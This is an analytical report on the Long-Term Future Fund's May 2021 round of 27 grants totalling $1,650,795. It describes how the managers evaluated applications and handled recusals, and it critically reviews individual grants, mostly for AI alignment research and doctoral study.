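# The Long-Term Future Fund's May 2021 grant round

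## The fund, the round and the 27 grants

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was a charitable fund that used donations to make grants meant to improve the long-term future. It was part of EA Funds, a family of donation funds in effective altruism, a movement of people who use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good. Its managers and many of its donors held some form of longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. The managers spent most of the money on reducing catastrophic risks, above all those from advanced AI. Many recipients worked on AI alignment, research on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (Lundin, 2026) reports that the managers made more than 820 grants, worth just under $35 million in total, between 2017 and August 2026, when they closed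 the fund.

In May 2021 the fund's managers reported on a round of 27 grants worth $1,650,795. EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) includes a writeup for every grant that explains why the fund made it and what might go wrong. The writeups are often blunt about the people and projects concerned.

### Who decided, and with whose money

The regular team was Asya Bergal (chair), Adam Gleave and Oliver Habryka. EA Funds chose them through a private appointment process held between December 2020 and February 2021 (Vollmer and Deere, 2021, *EA Funds has appointed new fund managers*). The team was also trying out guest managers, who made grants temporarily and under close supervision. The guest managers for this round were Daniel Eth, Evan Hubinger and Ozzie Gooen.

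None of the six managers worked on the fund full time. Bergal (2023) wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that managers usually spent three to ten hours a week on it, on top of another job. Bergal worked at Open Philanthropy, a large foundation that also funded AI safety work. Hubinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies AI alignment. Gooen built forecasting tools and had received $70,000 from the LTFF in April 2019. The field was small, and managers quite often knew or worked with applicants.

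The fund's money came from large and small donors, and it had little in reserve. In a public question session in December 2020, *Long-Term Future Fund: Ask Us Anything!* (2020), one manager put the balance at about $315,000 and guessed that the fund could usefully spend $2 million over the following year. By 29 March 2021 that guess looked low. Bergal (2021), in *The Long-Term Future Fund has room for more funding, right now*, told donors that the current round would use up most of the balance and that spending $4 million to $8 million for the year was no longer implausible. The managers then applied for $1 million to $1.5 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a separate grant programme financed largely by the investor Jaan Tallinn. In the next payout report, *July 2021*, Bergal, Habryka and colleagues noted that Tallinn gave the LTFF $675,000 through the SFF.

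### How an application became a grant

Most applicants applied unprompted, though the managers had also encouraged particular people to apply. The managers rejected 33 of the 129 applications at first sight and evaluated the other 96. They discussed each of these in its own document, instead of in one big spreadsheet as in earlier rounds. One manager told Bergal that the new system made it harder to keep track of the round.

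Fund managers evaluated applicants by reading their earlier work, asking other researchers for references and sometimes holding a call. They then scored the grant from −5 to +5, with 0 meaning no impact, and funded it if the average was high enough. At the end of 2020 the threshold was 2.5. Under this rule, one manager's strong support can get a grant funded even if the others are lukewarm. For example, scores of 5, 2, 2 and 2 average 2.75, which is enough to pass even though three of the four managers scored the grant below the threshold. One respondent in the question session defended the rule for this reason. Not every manager scored every grant. John Wentworth's grant, a highlight of the round, received the maximum score from four managers, a lower score from a fifth and no score from the sixth.

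Gooen estimated in one writeup that evaluating a typical $20,000 project well enough to fund it might take ten hours. At that rate, 96 applications would take 960 hours, or 160 per manager, which is at least sixteen weeks of work at ten hours a week. Weak applications presumably took far less time, but many decisions probably still rested on a fairly quick look, as managers acknowledged in several writeups.

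Where a manager was too close to an applicant, that manager stayed out of the voting and the final discussion. EA Funds attached notes of such recusals to five of the writeups:

- Hubinger stood aside on Adam Shimi, whom Hubinger was mentoring for about an hour a week.
- Eth and Gooen stood aside on David Manheim, whose project Eth co-led, and on the research organisation Rethink Priorities.
- Gleave stood aside on the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley.
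- Gleave and Habryka both stood aside on Daniel Filan's podcast, which left Bergal as the only regular manager voting.

A recused manager could still be consulted about a grant. Hubinger, who wrote up the CHAI grant, had asked Gleave early on about the two engineers it would pay, and counted Gleave's good opinion of their work in the grant's favour.

One grant came through the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Fellowship, a new programme for people starting organisations. In November 2020 Jade Leung had asked the LTFF to set aside up to $200,000 for the fellowship's projects. A committee with members from Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, Founders Pledge and EA Funds chose among five proposals. Only Josh Jacobson, who planned to research ways of keeping people safe and productive, accepted an award. It was worth up to $106,000 in two equal instalments, with the LTFF responsible for half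 of each. The table below therefore lists $26,500, and the fund held back a further $26,500 until Jacobson could show six months of satisfactory progress.

The managers' decisions were formally recommendations. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity that received the fund's money, carried out legal and financial checks that could stop a payment, and required grantees to report how they spent their grants. In April 2019, the managers initially announced recommendations worth $923,150, according to the forum version of *Long Term Future Fund* (2019). Two of them, worth $48,000, later dropped out, one because it failed CEA's legal requirements and the other because a private donor funded the project before CEA had decided.

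The writeup was the last step, and the managers showed it to the grantee before publishing it. This was considerate and probably made people more willing to apply, but readers cannot know which doubts a manager softened or left out as a result. The fund gives 2 April 2021 as the payout date. Bergal posted the writeups on the Effective Altruism Forum about eight weeks later, on 27 May, as *Long-Term Future Fund: May 2021 grant recommendations*.

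The managers withheld the name of one grantee, a researcher who received $33,000 to work on how AI systems can learn from human preferences, explore safely and cope with conditions unlike those of their training. Hubinger was "only moderately excited" about the project but more positive about the setting, since the applicant would collaborate with people at an established AI safety organisation. The managers agreed to anonymity because they found the applicant's reasons compelling, and they stated that nobody involved in the evaluation had a conflict of interest. They also asked an outsider, Daniel Ziegler of OpenAI, to look at the grant, and he called it "pretty solid". Donors could take some reassurance from this, though the fund chose Ziegler and published only those two words of his review.

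### The size of the round

Bergal took April 2019 as the last comparable round. Applications had risen by 42 per cent since then, from 91 to 129. The average request had risen from about $50,000 to about $80,000 and the median from about $25,000 to about $50,000, partly because projects were larger or longer and partly because people wanted higher salaries.

Bergal also wrote that the fund had made 13 grants in April 2019, for a total of $875,150. The total is right, but the count seems to be wrong. EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019) lists 21 recipients, whose grants add up to exactly $875,150. With 13 grants, the managers would have accepted 14 per cent of applications in 2019, and Bergal expected a slightly higher rate of 16 to 23 per cent in the new round. With 21 grants, the 2019 rate is 23 per cent. In 2021 the managers made 25 grants from 129 applications, or 19 per cent, and added two outside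 the normal cycle. They also passed two more grants, worth $120,000, to private funders. So the acceptance rate seems to have fallen a little, while spending nearly doubled because there were more grants and the average grant grew from about $42,000 to about $61,000.

Bergal conceded that the new team and process could have unintentionally lowered the bar for funding, but believed that the old team would have made much the same decisions. As chair, Bergal was not an independent judge of the round. The acceptance rate does not suggest a lower bar, but it is not conclusive, because EA Funds had promoted the fund more heavily and the applicant pool may have changed.

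Either way, the managers committed more in this round than in all of 2020, when they spent $1.4 million by EA Funds' count. Bergal later put the 2020 total at about $1.3 million, across 34 grants from 211 applications.

### Where the money went

EA Funds published the grants in one roughly alphabetical list. The five groups in this table are not the fund's own, and a few grants would fit in more than one.

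| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---:|---|
| *Individual research projects* | *$404,165* | |
| Tegan McCaslin | $80,401 | Further research on AI forecasting and strategy |
| David Manheim | $80,000 | Mapping how different risks from AI arise and relate, with a group of collaborators |
| Logan Strohl | $80,000 | A method of inquiry for fields that still lack settled concepts |
| Adam Shimi | $60,000 | A year of independent alignment research, as a move out of theoretical computer science |
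| John Wentworth | $35,000 | Tools to test whether AI systems come to use the same natural abstractions as people |
| Anonymous | $33,000 | AI safety research, mainly on learning from human preferences |
| Alexander Turner | $30,000 | A formal account of how AI systems could avoid side effects |
| David Reber | $3,273 | Extending a theoretical design for a cautious AI agent |
| Marc-Everin Carauleanu | $2,491 | A paper or blog post on lessons for alignment from evolution and cognition |
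| *Doctoral study* | *$351,869* | |
| Amon Elders | $250,000 | A doctorate in computer science with a focus on AI safety |
| Joel Becker | $42,000 | Research on forecasting and pandemics during an economics doctorate |
| Anonymous | $41,869 | Supplement for the third and fourth years of a machine-learning doctorate |
| Toby Bonvoisin | $18,000 | The first part of an Oxford doctorate on modelling viral pandemics |
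| *Field-building and academic support* | *$518,844* | |
| David Krueger | $200,000 | Computing and salaries for a new AI alignment group at Cambridge |
| AI Safety Camp | $85,000 | A virtual and a physical camp where people try out safety research |
| Anton Korinek | $71,500 | A free online course on the economics of transformative AI |
| Stanford Existential Risks Initiative | $60,000 | General support for a university programme on existential risk |
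| Center for Human-Compatible AI | $48,000 | Research engineers for technical projects |
| Naomi Nederlof | $34,064 | A six-week summer research programme for students in Switzerland |
| Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition | $15,000 | Running costs of a programme for gifted high-school students |
| Daniel Filan | $5,280 | Technical costs of a podcast on research into existential risk from AI |
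| *Other research and policy projects* | *$238,417* | |
| Legal Priorities Project | $135,000 | Staff for academic legal research from a longtermist standpoint |
| Rethink Priorities | $70,000 | Research on global security, forecasting and public communication |
| Josh Jacobson | $26,500 | Research on physical ways to protect people and make them more productive |
| Jess Whittlestone and Shahar Avin | $6,917 | A research assistant for a project on the lessons of COVID-19 |
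| *Pandemic technology* | *$137,500* | |
| Po-Shen Loh | $100,000 | Development and publicity for a pandemic-warning app |
| Sam Chorlton | $37,500 | Software for analysing genetic material from the environment |
| **Total** | **$1,650,795** | |

The median grant was $42,000. Elders, Krueger and the Legal Priorities Project together received $585,000, more than a third of the total. The four smallest grants totaled less than $18,000.

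Fifteen of the 27 grants directly concerned AI, and they account for $1,025,814, or 62 per cent of the money. Including Strohl's project would bring the count to sixteen, since Strohl hoped to help alignment researchers, among others. The rest went mostly to work on pandemics, law, forecasting and catastrophic risk in general.

It is harder to say how much went to individuals. Only six of the 27 recipients are listed as organisations, but some of the people named represented teams. Krueger was hiring for a laboratory, Manheim was sharing the money among collaborators, and Loh and Chorlton each led a small group building a product. Counting only the first two groups in the table gives a more cautious estimate of 13 grants worth $756,034, a little under half the total, though this still includes Manheim's team.

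### The $220,000 expected back

The managers expected to recover up to $220,000 of this money, because they had agreed with SFF to share the cost of two grants. SFF was likely to support both projects but had not yet decided, so the LTFF paid first.

SFF would send the LTFF the first $120,000 of whatever it awarded to Krueger's Cambridge group. Gleave, who wrote up the grant, described this as a fair way to split the cost.

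Loh's grant was closer to a loan. Loh founded NOVID, an app that warned users when an infection was a few steps away in their network of contacts. Gooen thought the project was a better fit for other funders, partly because it needed far more than the LTFF could give, but those funders would take months and NOVID needed a commitment sooner. Under the agreement, Loh's project would keep the first $100,000 of any SFF award, and the next $100,000 would go to the LTFF. The LTFF would get back $50,000 from an award of $150,000, and the full $100,000 from an award of $200,000 or more.

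The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists $1,000,000 from Tallinn for Krueger's group, far more than was needed to trigger repayment of the whole $120,000. It does not list NOVID by name, but it does list Loh's company Expii, Inc., with $347,000 from Tallinn and $41,000 from a second funder, Jed McCaleb. If that award counted under the agreement, the LTFF was also owed the full $100,000, and its net cost for the round fell to $1,430,795. It is less clear whether the LTFF received the money. The list of updates at the start of its next payout report includes Tallinn's $675,000 but no repayment, and SFF warned that some of the announced awards might still fall through.

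Besides managing the LTFF, Habryka was one of six "recommenders" in that SFF round, who advised Tallinn and McCaleb by estimating how much good further money would do at each applicant organisation. The applicants included Krueger's group, Expii and the LTFF itself. Each recommender could also veto SFF's public endorsement of any grant. Unlike the LTFF's writeups, SFF's announcement includes no recusal notes, so an outsider cannot tell what part, if any, Habryka played in those three awards.

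## Grants to individual researchers

Nine of the 27 grants paid people to pursue their own research projects. Excluding one anonymous grantee, the fund gave eight people a total of $371,165. Several were independent researchers, who lived on grants and had no employer or university post. The fund's managers often had little evidence for judging them beyond their earlier writing and other people's opinions, and in some cases had a much higher opinion of the applicant than of the application.

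### John Wentworth and the natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth had published many articles on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of alignment. He received $35,000 to build tools for testing what he called the natural abstraction hypothesis. The hypothesis is roughly that the world can be summarized well in certain ways, and that very different minds will end up using much the same summaries. To predict what a gearbox will do, for example, one needs to know the angle of each gear but almost nothing about its atoms.

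*Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) splits the hypothesis into three claims. The first is that, for most physical systems, a short summary captures everything that matters far away from the system. The second is that these summaries are the concepts people use every day, and the third is that a wide variety of other learning systems will arrive at them too. The hypothesis matters for alignment because people care about things like trees and other people, not arrangements of particles. If an AI system learned the same concepts, its designers would find it much easier to specify what they wanted.

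Four managers gave Wentworth's grant the top score. Hubinger, who wrote it up, thought the work could help researchers understand what goes on inside AI models. He also argued that, regardless of the project, researchers who have already done good work should have "a sort of tenure" so that they feel free to follow ideas that excite them even if nobody else is convinced. He counted it as outside evidence that Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski were very positive about Wentworth's work, though both were Hubinger's colleagues at MIRI.

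The comparison with tenure is loose. Hubinger offered Wentworth the freedom to choose a topic, but not the security. A tenured professor keeps a salary however the research turns out, while Wentworth would have to apply again within months. Renewals also tended to face a higher bar than first grants, as Gleave explained in the fund's December 2020 question session. The fund was willing to back projects that would probably fail, but it did not want to fund a project again after it had clearly failed.

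Wentworth needed that freedom almost immediately. He had planned to simulate physical systems, compute which information survives at a distance, and then check whether trained models learn it. He eventually wanted to build an "abstraction thermometer", a program that could examine any environment and list the natural concepts in it. But doing the computations directly required far too much computing power. He hoped to extend a method he already had for simple linear systems by treating small regions of more complicated systems as if they were linear.

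Wentworth wrote in a September 2021 project update that this plan "ran straight into a brick wall" because of chaos, the tendency of tiny differences to grow until they swamp everything else. Chaos destroys most information about a system, and in Wentworth's view the natural summary is the information that survives. One cannot tell what will survive by looking at a small region, because that depends on how the whole system behaves.

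Wentworth went back to theory. His main result, which he called the Telephone Theorem, was that as information passes through successive layers of a system, in the long run it is either perfectly conserved or completely lost. It survives only in quantities that are exactly equal in different parts of the system. He had found the core of this early on but dropped it as a dead end, then realised two and a half months later that it applied much more widely than he had thought. A funder that insisted on the original milestones might have stopped him before then. However, his six months of work produced none of the planned experiments on chaotic systems.

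The fund's managers were satisfied and later in 2021 recommended another $50,000 for six months of open-ended research, according to Bergal, Habryka and colleagues. They passed this grant to a private funder because they thought such general work might fall outside what a charity could pay for. They also gave Aysajan Eziz $45,000 for a nine-month apprenticeship with Wentworth. Habryka knew little about Eziz but wanted more people working on this research.

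Chan, Lang and Jenner were less sure about the progress. Their paper *Natural Abstractions* (2023) formally proves several of the results, which suggests that they took the work seriously, but they doubted that the project had come much closer to a major empirical test in its first two years. Wentworth largely accepted a related criticism, that several of his central claims still lacked theoretical support.

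The theory has become firmer since then. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables. They ask when Alice can be certain that her concept is translatable into Bob's terms. Their answer is that her hidden variable, Λ, must meet two conditions:

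- **Mediation:** given Λ, the observations X₁ and X₂ are independent, so neither provides any further information about the other.
- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone is enough to determine Λ, and so is X₂ alone. In the approximate version, the remaining uncertainty H(Λ | Xᵢ) is at most some small number ε for each observation.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both. We can determine the temperature from any large chunk of the gas, and once we know it, the detailed state of one chunk gives us no more information about a distant one.

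Bob's variable must also account for everything that connects X₁ and X₂. Since each observation determines Alice's concept, the information in her concept is part of that connection, and Bob's variable must contain it. Conversely, Bob can use either X₁ or X₂ itself as his hidden variable. Alice can be sure of a translation in both cases only if each observation determines her concept, which is the redundancy condition.

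This is a real result, but it leaves much of the 2021 hypothesis open. Some systems have no natural latents, and the theorem does not establish that people or neural networks use them where they exist. In his end-of-year review, *The Plan*, Wentworth (2025) called natural latents a major foothold but wrote that his main focus had moved to finding the next one. He still did not know how best to represent natural concepts, or how to derive the laws that relate them. One commenter objected that concepts like love and humour may depend on the kind of mind that has them, in which case an AI system might never find them natural.

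*Natural abstractions*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, puts the number of full-time researchers on the topic at between one and ten. *Math for AI safety* (2026) brings the question to mathematicians outside that group, inviting them to work on such problems, and presents natural latents as "a first answer". This seems a good return on a $35,000 grant, although nobody has yet built the proposed tool for measuring abstractions.

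### Adam Shimi and the problem of working alone

Gleave was more reluctant than some of his colleagues to fund people outside organisations. He said in the question session that it was hard to do great work independently, and he wanted a compelling case that no organisation would suit the applicant. Other managers worried more about bad incentives inside established institutions, especially universities.

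Adam Shimi asked for $60,000 to spend a year on independent alignment research after a doctorate in theoretical computer science. He wanted to explain existing research more clearly and to formally define goal-directedness, the property that makes it reasonable to describe a system as pursuing a goal. Gleave, who had liked Shimi's literature review on this topic, doubted that everyone would accept a single definition but expected that the attempt would expose hidden assumptions and make arguments less confused.

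Three things helped Shimi meet the high bar. He had completed a PhD in 2020, so he had some practice at doing research with little supervision. Hubinger mentored him weekly, which gave him some accountability and a second opinion. Shimi also wanted to work at an organisation in the long run but was struggling to find a job during the pandemic, so the grant would support him while he looked and would not commit the fund to supporting an independent career.

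Gleave's main doubt was about Shimi's PhD. Shimi's papers on distributed computing had only six citations in total, though one had appeared at a leading conference. Gleave did not know the field well enough to judge the papers and relied mostly on Shimi's newer writing about AI. This was probably right, because citations to recent papers in a specialised field are weak evidence of how someone will do in a different one, though Shimi's record in alignment was also very short.

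The wider disagreement is about what a funder can infer from an applicant's lack of a job offer. A participant in the question session pointed out that entry-level posts in AI safety were so competitive that failing to get one was little evidence of a person's ability. Bergal agreed, and gave this as one reason for being excited about independent work. Gleave largely agreed about the competition, but preferred to help organisations grow faster, because they offer structure and mentoring. The participant replied that the founders of the existing organisations had had no safety mentors themselves. That is true, but those founders are a sample of people who succeeded, so we can't infer from them how many others tried to work alone and got nowhere.

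Later in 2021 the fund gave Shimi another $17,355 because money was tight and he thought a top-up would make him more productive. He then joined Conjecture, an AI safety company, where in 2022 he ran an incubator called Refine. It was meant to produce independent researchers with their own research agendas, but judging by Shimi's retrospective it did not succeed. This is some evidence that independent researchers are hard to produce on purpose, even for someone who has recently been one, though it does not prove Gleave right, since one incubator can fail for many reasons.

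### Tegan McCaslin's third grant

The fund gave Tegan McCaslin $80,401 to continue her independent research on AI forecasting and strategy. Her work under two earlier grants from the fund had produced a report comparing primate and bird brains, and a draft comparing biological evolution with deep learning, the method behind modern AI systems. The draft examined how efficiently each process improves cognitive abilities, and whether the same tasks are hard for both.

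Eth thought these were ambitious questions that academics would mostly avoid as too speculative. Evolution is the only process known to have produced human-level intelligence, yet few people in effective altruism had studied it for clues about AI. He found McCaslin's reasoning careful and her conclusions largely supported. He criticized both projects for relying on very few data points, and suspected that more data existed and would be worth the effort to find.

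Eth also had some doubts about whether independent research was the best arrangement for McCaslin. Because this was her third grant, he used the writeup to set out what can go wrong when someone works alone for years. The worst outcome, he thought, is that the work drifts away from what the field needs and ends up with almost no value. He saw no sign of this in McCaslin's case and credited her judgment. Independent researchers also get too little feedback on their projects and skills. They have no organisation to circulate their work, so even good research may find few readers, and Eth thought this had already happened to McCaslin's.

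To get both feedback and readers, he recommended publishing unfinished work more widely, for instance on the Effective Altruism Forum. McCaslin had shown drafts to some senior researchers, but a public post could reach people she did not know to ask. He added that attracting readers usually also takes active promotion. The advice is sensible and inexpensive, though it puts the burden on the researcher. A forum post may attract no useful comments, while a supervisor or colleague has some obligation to read a draft. Publishing also does not reliably prevent drift, since forum readers can encourage work that matters little.

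### Logan Strohl and "naturalism"

Logan Strohl, who had worked at the Center for Applied Rationality, an organisation that teaches reasoning techniques, received $80,000 to develop a way of investigating subjects that still lack settled concepts. Strohl called it "naturalism", after nineteenth-century naturalists. An investigator observes something patiently and directly and tries not to force it into existing categories, hoping to notice what those categories obscure.

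Habryka thought the project would probably not produce much of value. He supported it because he believed the main obstacle in alignment was not a shortage of people. New researchers often found the problems too large and vague to work on, and even experienced ones had trouble building on each other's ideas. A technique that helped with this could make many of them more productive. He had some reason to think such techniques existed, because alignment researchers often told him how useful they found Focusing, Eugene Gendlin's method for putting a vague inner sense into words, and Strohl's approach seemed to descend from it.

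The argument works only if the payoff is large. If the chance of success were one in ten, for example, the fund would be paying $800,000 per success, nearly half of what it spent on the whole round. Habryka gave no figures. He collected many very positive references for Strohl, whom he knew from a few workshops. He also liked the plan to work closely with a few researchers instead of theorising about thought from an armchair. At the time, Strohl had published only the first post of a planned series.

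When the writeups appeared, a commenter said that Strohl's goals faintly resembled those of Leverage Research, a controversial organisation that had also studied how people think. Habryka replied that he had never been very excited about Leverage's work, which he thought had been too inward-looking and had relied on assumptions about the mind that seemed wrong. He thought Strohl made fewer such assumptions and was trying to be useful to people outside their own group.

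The same commenter asked how anyone would recognise success. Habryka said he would look at whether the people working with Strohl seemed to benefit, and whether they later named the programme as a major influence on their research habits or careers. In the long run, he hoped the ideas would get "into the groundwater", as Focusing had. He also expected to try the material on his own research problems and perhaps persuade colleagues to do the same.

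These are reasonable signs to look for so early, but they are also quite easy to meet. People who volunteer for a course in thinking tend to report that it helped, and Habryka set no deadline or threshold. He would also be judging a grant he had recommended. A donor who wanted to know whether the $80,000 had been well spent would mostly have to rely on his assessment.

### When the manager doubted the project

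Alexander Turner received $30,000, his third grant of that size. He was working on impact measures, ways of defining and limiting an AI system's side effects. In 2019 Habryka had thought this approach very unlikely to solve the central problems of alignment, but he admired how Turner worked. Turner had taught himself the necessary mathematics from textbooks, reviewed them publicly, asked for criticism early and quickly made original contributions.

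Habryka wrote in 2019 that he would not have recommended the grant, or at least not one so large, without the support of other researchers whose judgment he trusted. If they had not been excited about Turner's work, he would have worried that the grant might draw attention away from more promising approaches. By September 2020 Turner's results had made him substantially more open to the approach, though he remained sceptical. In 2021 he hardly looked at the application again, which saved time but meant that the third decision rested largely on the first two. That September Turner appeared on Filan's podcast, which the fund had supported in the same round, to explain his work.

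David Manheim's 2019 grant was also for a project that did not excite Habryka. Habryka trusted Manheim's judgment about what was worth doing, partly because Manheim discussed his ideas openly where others could challenge them. The new grant was harder to justify on that basis. It gave $80,000 to Manheim and six collaborators, or about $11,400 each if split evenly, to map the uncertainties behind different risks from AI, ask experts about them and build an interactive model of the results. Habryka found the plan vague for such a large team, and he did not know everyone on it. His best guess was that the grant would simply give some promising people more time to think about AI risk.

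Manheim received another $70,000 later in 2021, for six months of work on policy and biological risks and for setting up a longtermist organisation in Israel. Habryka again did not look very closely at the grant, and this time relied on the fact that the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, would gladly have employed Manheim but could not pay him.

Hubinger stretched his tenure argument furthest for David Reber, who received $3,273. Reber wanted to build a working demonstration of a cautious AI agent that Michael Cohen and colleagues had designed on paper. Hubinger suspected that the design's guarantees would not hold in deep learning, where developers have limited control over what kind of agent training produces. But Cohen had a strong record and was keen to work with Reber, so Hubinger extended Cohen's "tenure" to him. An expert's willingness to work with an applicant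 is useful evidence, but weaker than the applicant's own record.

Marc-Everin Carauleanu had almost no record in AI safety when he asked for $2,491 to study how humans evolved to care about each other for their own sake. Hubinger found the question exciting and thought choosing it showed good taste in research. Carauleanu later worked on "self-other overlap", a technique that encourages AI models to represent themselves and others in similar ways. The themes are related, but that is not enough to credit the later work to this grant.

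In both cases Hubinger noted that the small sum lowered the bar, though he did not give this much weight. A lower bar makes more sense when we count the managers' time, since a thorough investigation could easily cost more than the grant. Otherwise the sum would be an odd reason, because a small grant can be as poor a use of each dollar as a large one. A small grant can also be a cheap way to learn about someone. Reber, who was by then doing a PhD at Columbia, received $20,000 in the second half of 2021 to free up time for reading about AI safety and finding mentors. But Bergal and colleagues explain that the managers refused to pay for him to stop teaching because they were still unsure about his research.

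### Should a fund pay for talent or for projects?

While the managers were still deciding on the round, a commenter called xccf challenged Bergal on the fund's approach. If the fund refuses to buy someone's time at a given wage, xccf reasoned, it must think the work is worth less than the wage, so most applicants would do more good by taking an ordinary job and donating the money. Bergal answered that turning down one proposal did not mean the person had nothing better to offer, but that helping people find better projects would take mentoring, which the fund did not have time to provide.

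That led xccf to suggest funding anyone above a certain level of talent and worrying less about the project. This would save the managers work and stop applicants from tailoring their ideas to what the managers already believed.

Bergal replied that the fund did weigh talent heavily, and sometimes funded work it was less excited about in order to support a career. But Bergal said low-quality work could damage a young field, because able people would see it, decide the researchers were amateurs and stay away. Bergal's example was cryonics, the practice of freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later, which mainstream scientists never took seriously. It is a poor comparison, because cryonics has the more basic problem that nobody has ever revived a frozen person, and Bergal conceded that few bad grants would do that much damage. Bad work could still plausibly put able people off, since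 people do judge an unfamiliar field by the first few things they read.

xccf thought that bad work was more likely to be forgotten, and that the greater danger was the fund screening out unconventional thinkers. xccf argued that even academic reviewers, who have more time and can read the finished paper, often fail to recognise important work, and cited a list of 34 cases in which reviewers had rejected research that later won a Nobel Prize. The list shows that reviewers make serious mistakes, but not how often, and it leaves out the bad papers they were right to reject. It also shows that rejected scientists could usually publish somewhere else. Alignment researchers in 2021 had far fewer other sources of funding, which is the strongest reason to share xccf's worry.

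Bergal pointed out that the fund had deliberately chosen managers with different views and gave great weight to a single manager's strong enthusiasm. The grants to Turner and Manheim show that a sceptical manager could still say yes. That answers part of the objection, but both men already had supporters whom the managers trusted. An unconventional applicant without such contacts would have found it much harder to show any talent, and xccf's proposal would not have changed that. On balance, Bergal was right to keep looking at projects, because the proposal may be the only evidence of talent that someone with no record can offer.

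## Grants for doctoral study, a new laboratory and a training camp

Doctoral students had many possible funders, unlike independent researchers, because governments, universities and supervisors all pay for doctorates. When a student applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, the managers therefore had to ask why nobody else was already funding the work.

### Amon Elders and adverse selection

The largest grant of the round, $250,000, went to Amon Elders for a doctorate in AI under Michael Osborne. Elders had not settled on a topic but was most interested in robustness and distributional shift, or how AI systems behave when conditions differ from those in training. According to EA Funds, he had a master's degree with distinction from University College London, a year's experience as a research assistant in Genoa and one published paper, as third author.

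Gleave, who wrote up the grant, thought there was a strong case for paying talented people to do relevant doctorates, which teach research skills and provide a useful credential. But he often hesitated to do so because of adverse selection, the risk that a funder mostly sees applicants whom other funders have already turned down. Suppose 100 strong and 100 weak students want funding, and other funders support 90 of the strong ones and 30 of the weak ones. Only 10 of the remaining 80 students are strong, or one in eight, compared with half of the original group.

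This worried Gleave much less in Elders's case, because most other funders had never considered him. Britain had little doctoral funding for foreign students after Brexit, and the few remaining sources had early deadlines, so waiting for them would have delayed his doctorate by a year. Elders also received five doctoral offers, including ones from Oxford, Cambridge, Imperial College and University College London. These are good evidence of his ability, though slightly weaker than they look, because having his own funding helped him get a place.

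Bergal used similar reasoning for Toby Bonvoisin, whose offer from Oxford came too late for him to find other money for the first seven months. His $18,000 grant let him avoid taking out a loan or postponing his studies. In both cases the fund covered a gap caused by the timetable of academic funding, which is a much better reason for an applicant to be short of money than repeated rejections.

It is less clear how much difference the $250,000 made. Gleave wrote elsewhere in the same report that the fund's doctoral grants had probably most often let people start sooner, without changing their careers in the long run. If Elders could have found a scholarship the following year, the fund paid for a whole doctorate so that it could start one year earlier. Otherwise, the grant may have added a researcher to the field. This second outcome is more likely than usual because Elders was excluded from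 most scholarships, but Gleave did not estimate the odds.

Gleave's main concern was that Elders might choose topics irrelevant to the long-term future. Elders could change direction after the doctorate, but research directions tend to be "sticky", as Gleave put it, partly because teams hire people who have already done similar work. This concern is separate from adverse selection, since a university can judge a student's ability correctly and have no interest in whether he works on AI safety. Gleave was somewhat reassured that Elders's supervisor, Osborne, was also advising Reber's collaborator, Michael Cohen. The public record does not make clear how the doctorate turned out, and a student's low profile is not evidence that it went badly.

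### The price of an extra hour

The fund also gave $41,869 to an unnamed student for the third and fourth years of a doctorate in machine learning. He already had a stipend of £15,000 a year, or about $21,000, and the fund had supported him once before, in 2019. He expected to spend the grant on things like home office equipment, a cleaning service and meal replacements to save time cooking.

Gleave guessed that $20,000 a year would let a student in this position do two to eight more hours of productive work a week. Over roughly 50 weeks that comes to between 100 and 400 hours, at a cost of $50 to $200 each. He compared this with what he would pay for an hour of a typical junior AI safety researcher's time:

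| Extra hours a week | Cost per hour | Gleave's attitude at that price |
|---:|---:|---|
| 8 | $50 | Very keen |
| 4 | $100 | Weakly in favour |
| 2 | $200 | Leaning against, but unsure |

The student would therefore need to gain about four hours a week for Gleave to be even weakly in favour. That seems possible but far from certain. Quicker meals and a cleaner could easily free that much time, but the student might not spend all of it on research, and he might have bought some of these things anyway.

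The quality of the student matters more than the number of hours gained. Gleave said he could easily go four times higher or lower on price, depending on the person. For a student at the top of that range, he would weakly favour paying $400 an hour, and one extra hour a week would be enough to justify the grant. For a student at the bottom, he would pay only $25 an hour, and the grant would have to add 16 hours a week, twice his most optimistic guess. The value of an hour therefore varies by a factor of sixteen, while the estimates of hours gained vary only by a factor of four. The calculation helps rule out weak candidates, but the decision depends mostly on a judgment about the student.

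Gleave's figures are for an hour of safety research, but none of the student's work so far had aimed directly at improving the long-term future. Gleave defended this as a reasonable way to build skills, since students get the most detailed feedback when they work on the same things as the people around them. Still, an hour of general training is presumably worth less than an hour of safety research. If it is worth half as much, every price in the table doubles, and even eight extra hours a week would only just make the grant attractive. However, the hourly figures leave out the large effect a good doctoral record has on later jobs, especially in universities.

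Gleave estimated that there was about a 25 per cent chance that the student would not switch to relevant work within three years, in which case Gleave would regret the grant. If the extra hours are worthless without the switch, this risk raises their effective price by only about a third, so a price of $100 becomes about $133. Gleave was fairly confident that the student would switch because the student had done internships at safety organisations and was already considering research related to AI forecasting. Outsiders cannot check whether Gleave was right because the student is anonymous.

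Gleave added that he would pay slightly more to help an existing researcher than to add a new one. He preferred ten researchers who each produce 1.1 units of work to eleven who each produce 1 unit, even though the total is the same. He thought each new person makes it harder for researchers to keep up with one another, and he agreed with Bergal that a field's reputation affects who joins it. These are sensible reasons for a small preference, but they would be weaker if the eleventh person had ideas that the other ten lacked, which is quite likely in a field where researchers do not yet know which approaches will work.

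### David Krueger's group at Cambridge

David Krueger had just joined the Cambridge faculty and wanted to start a group working on deep learning and AI alignment. He had co-written several AI safety research agendas and published technical work on the subject. The fund gave him $200,000 for doctoral students and computing, though it expected the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) to cover part of this.

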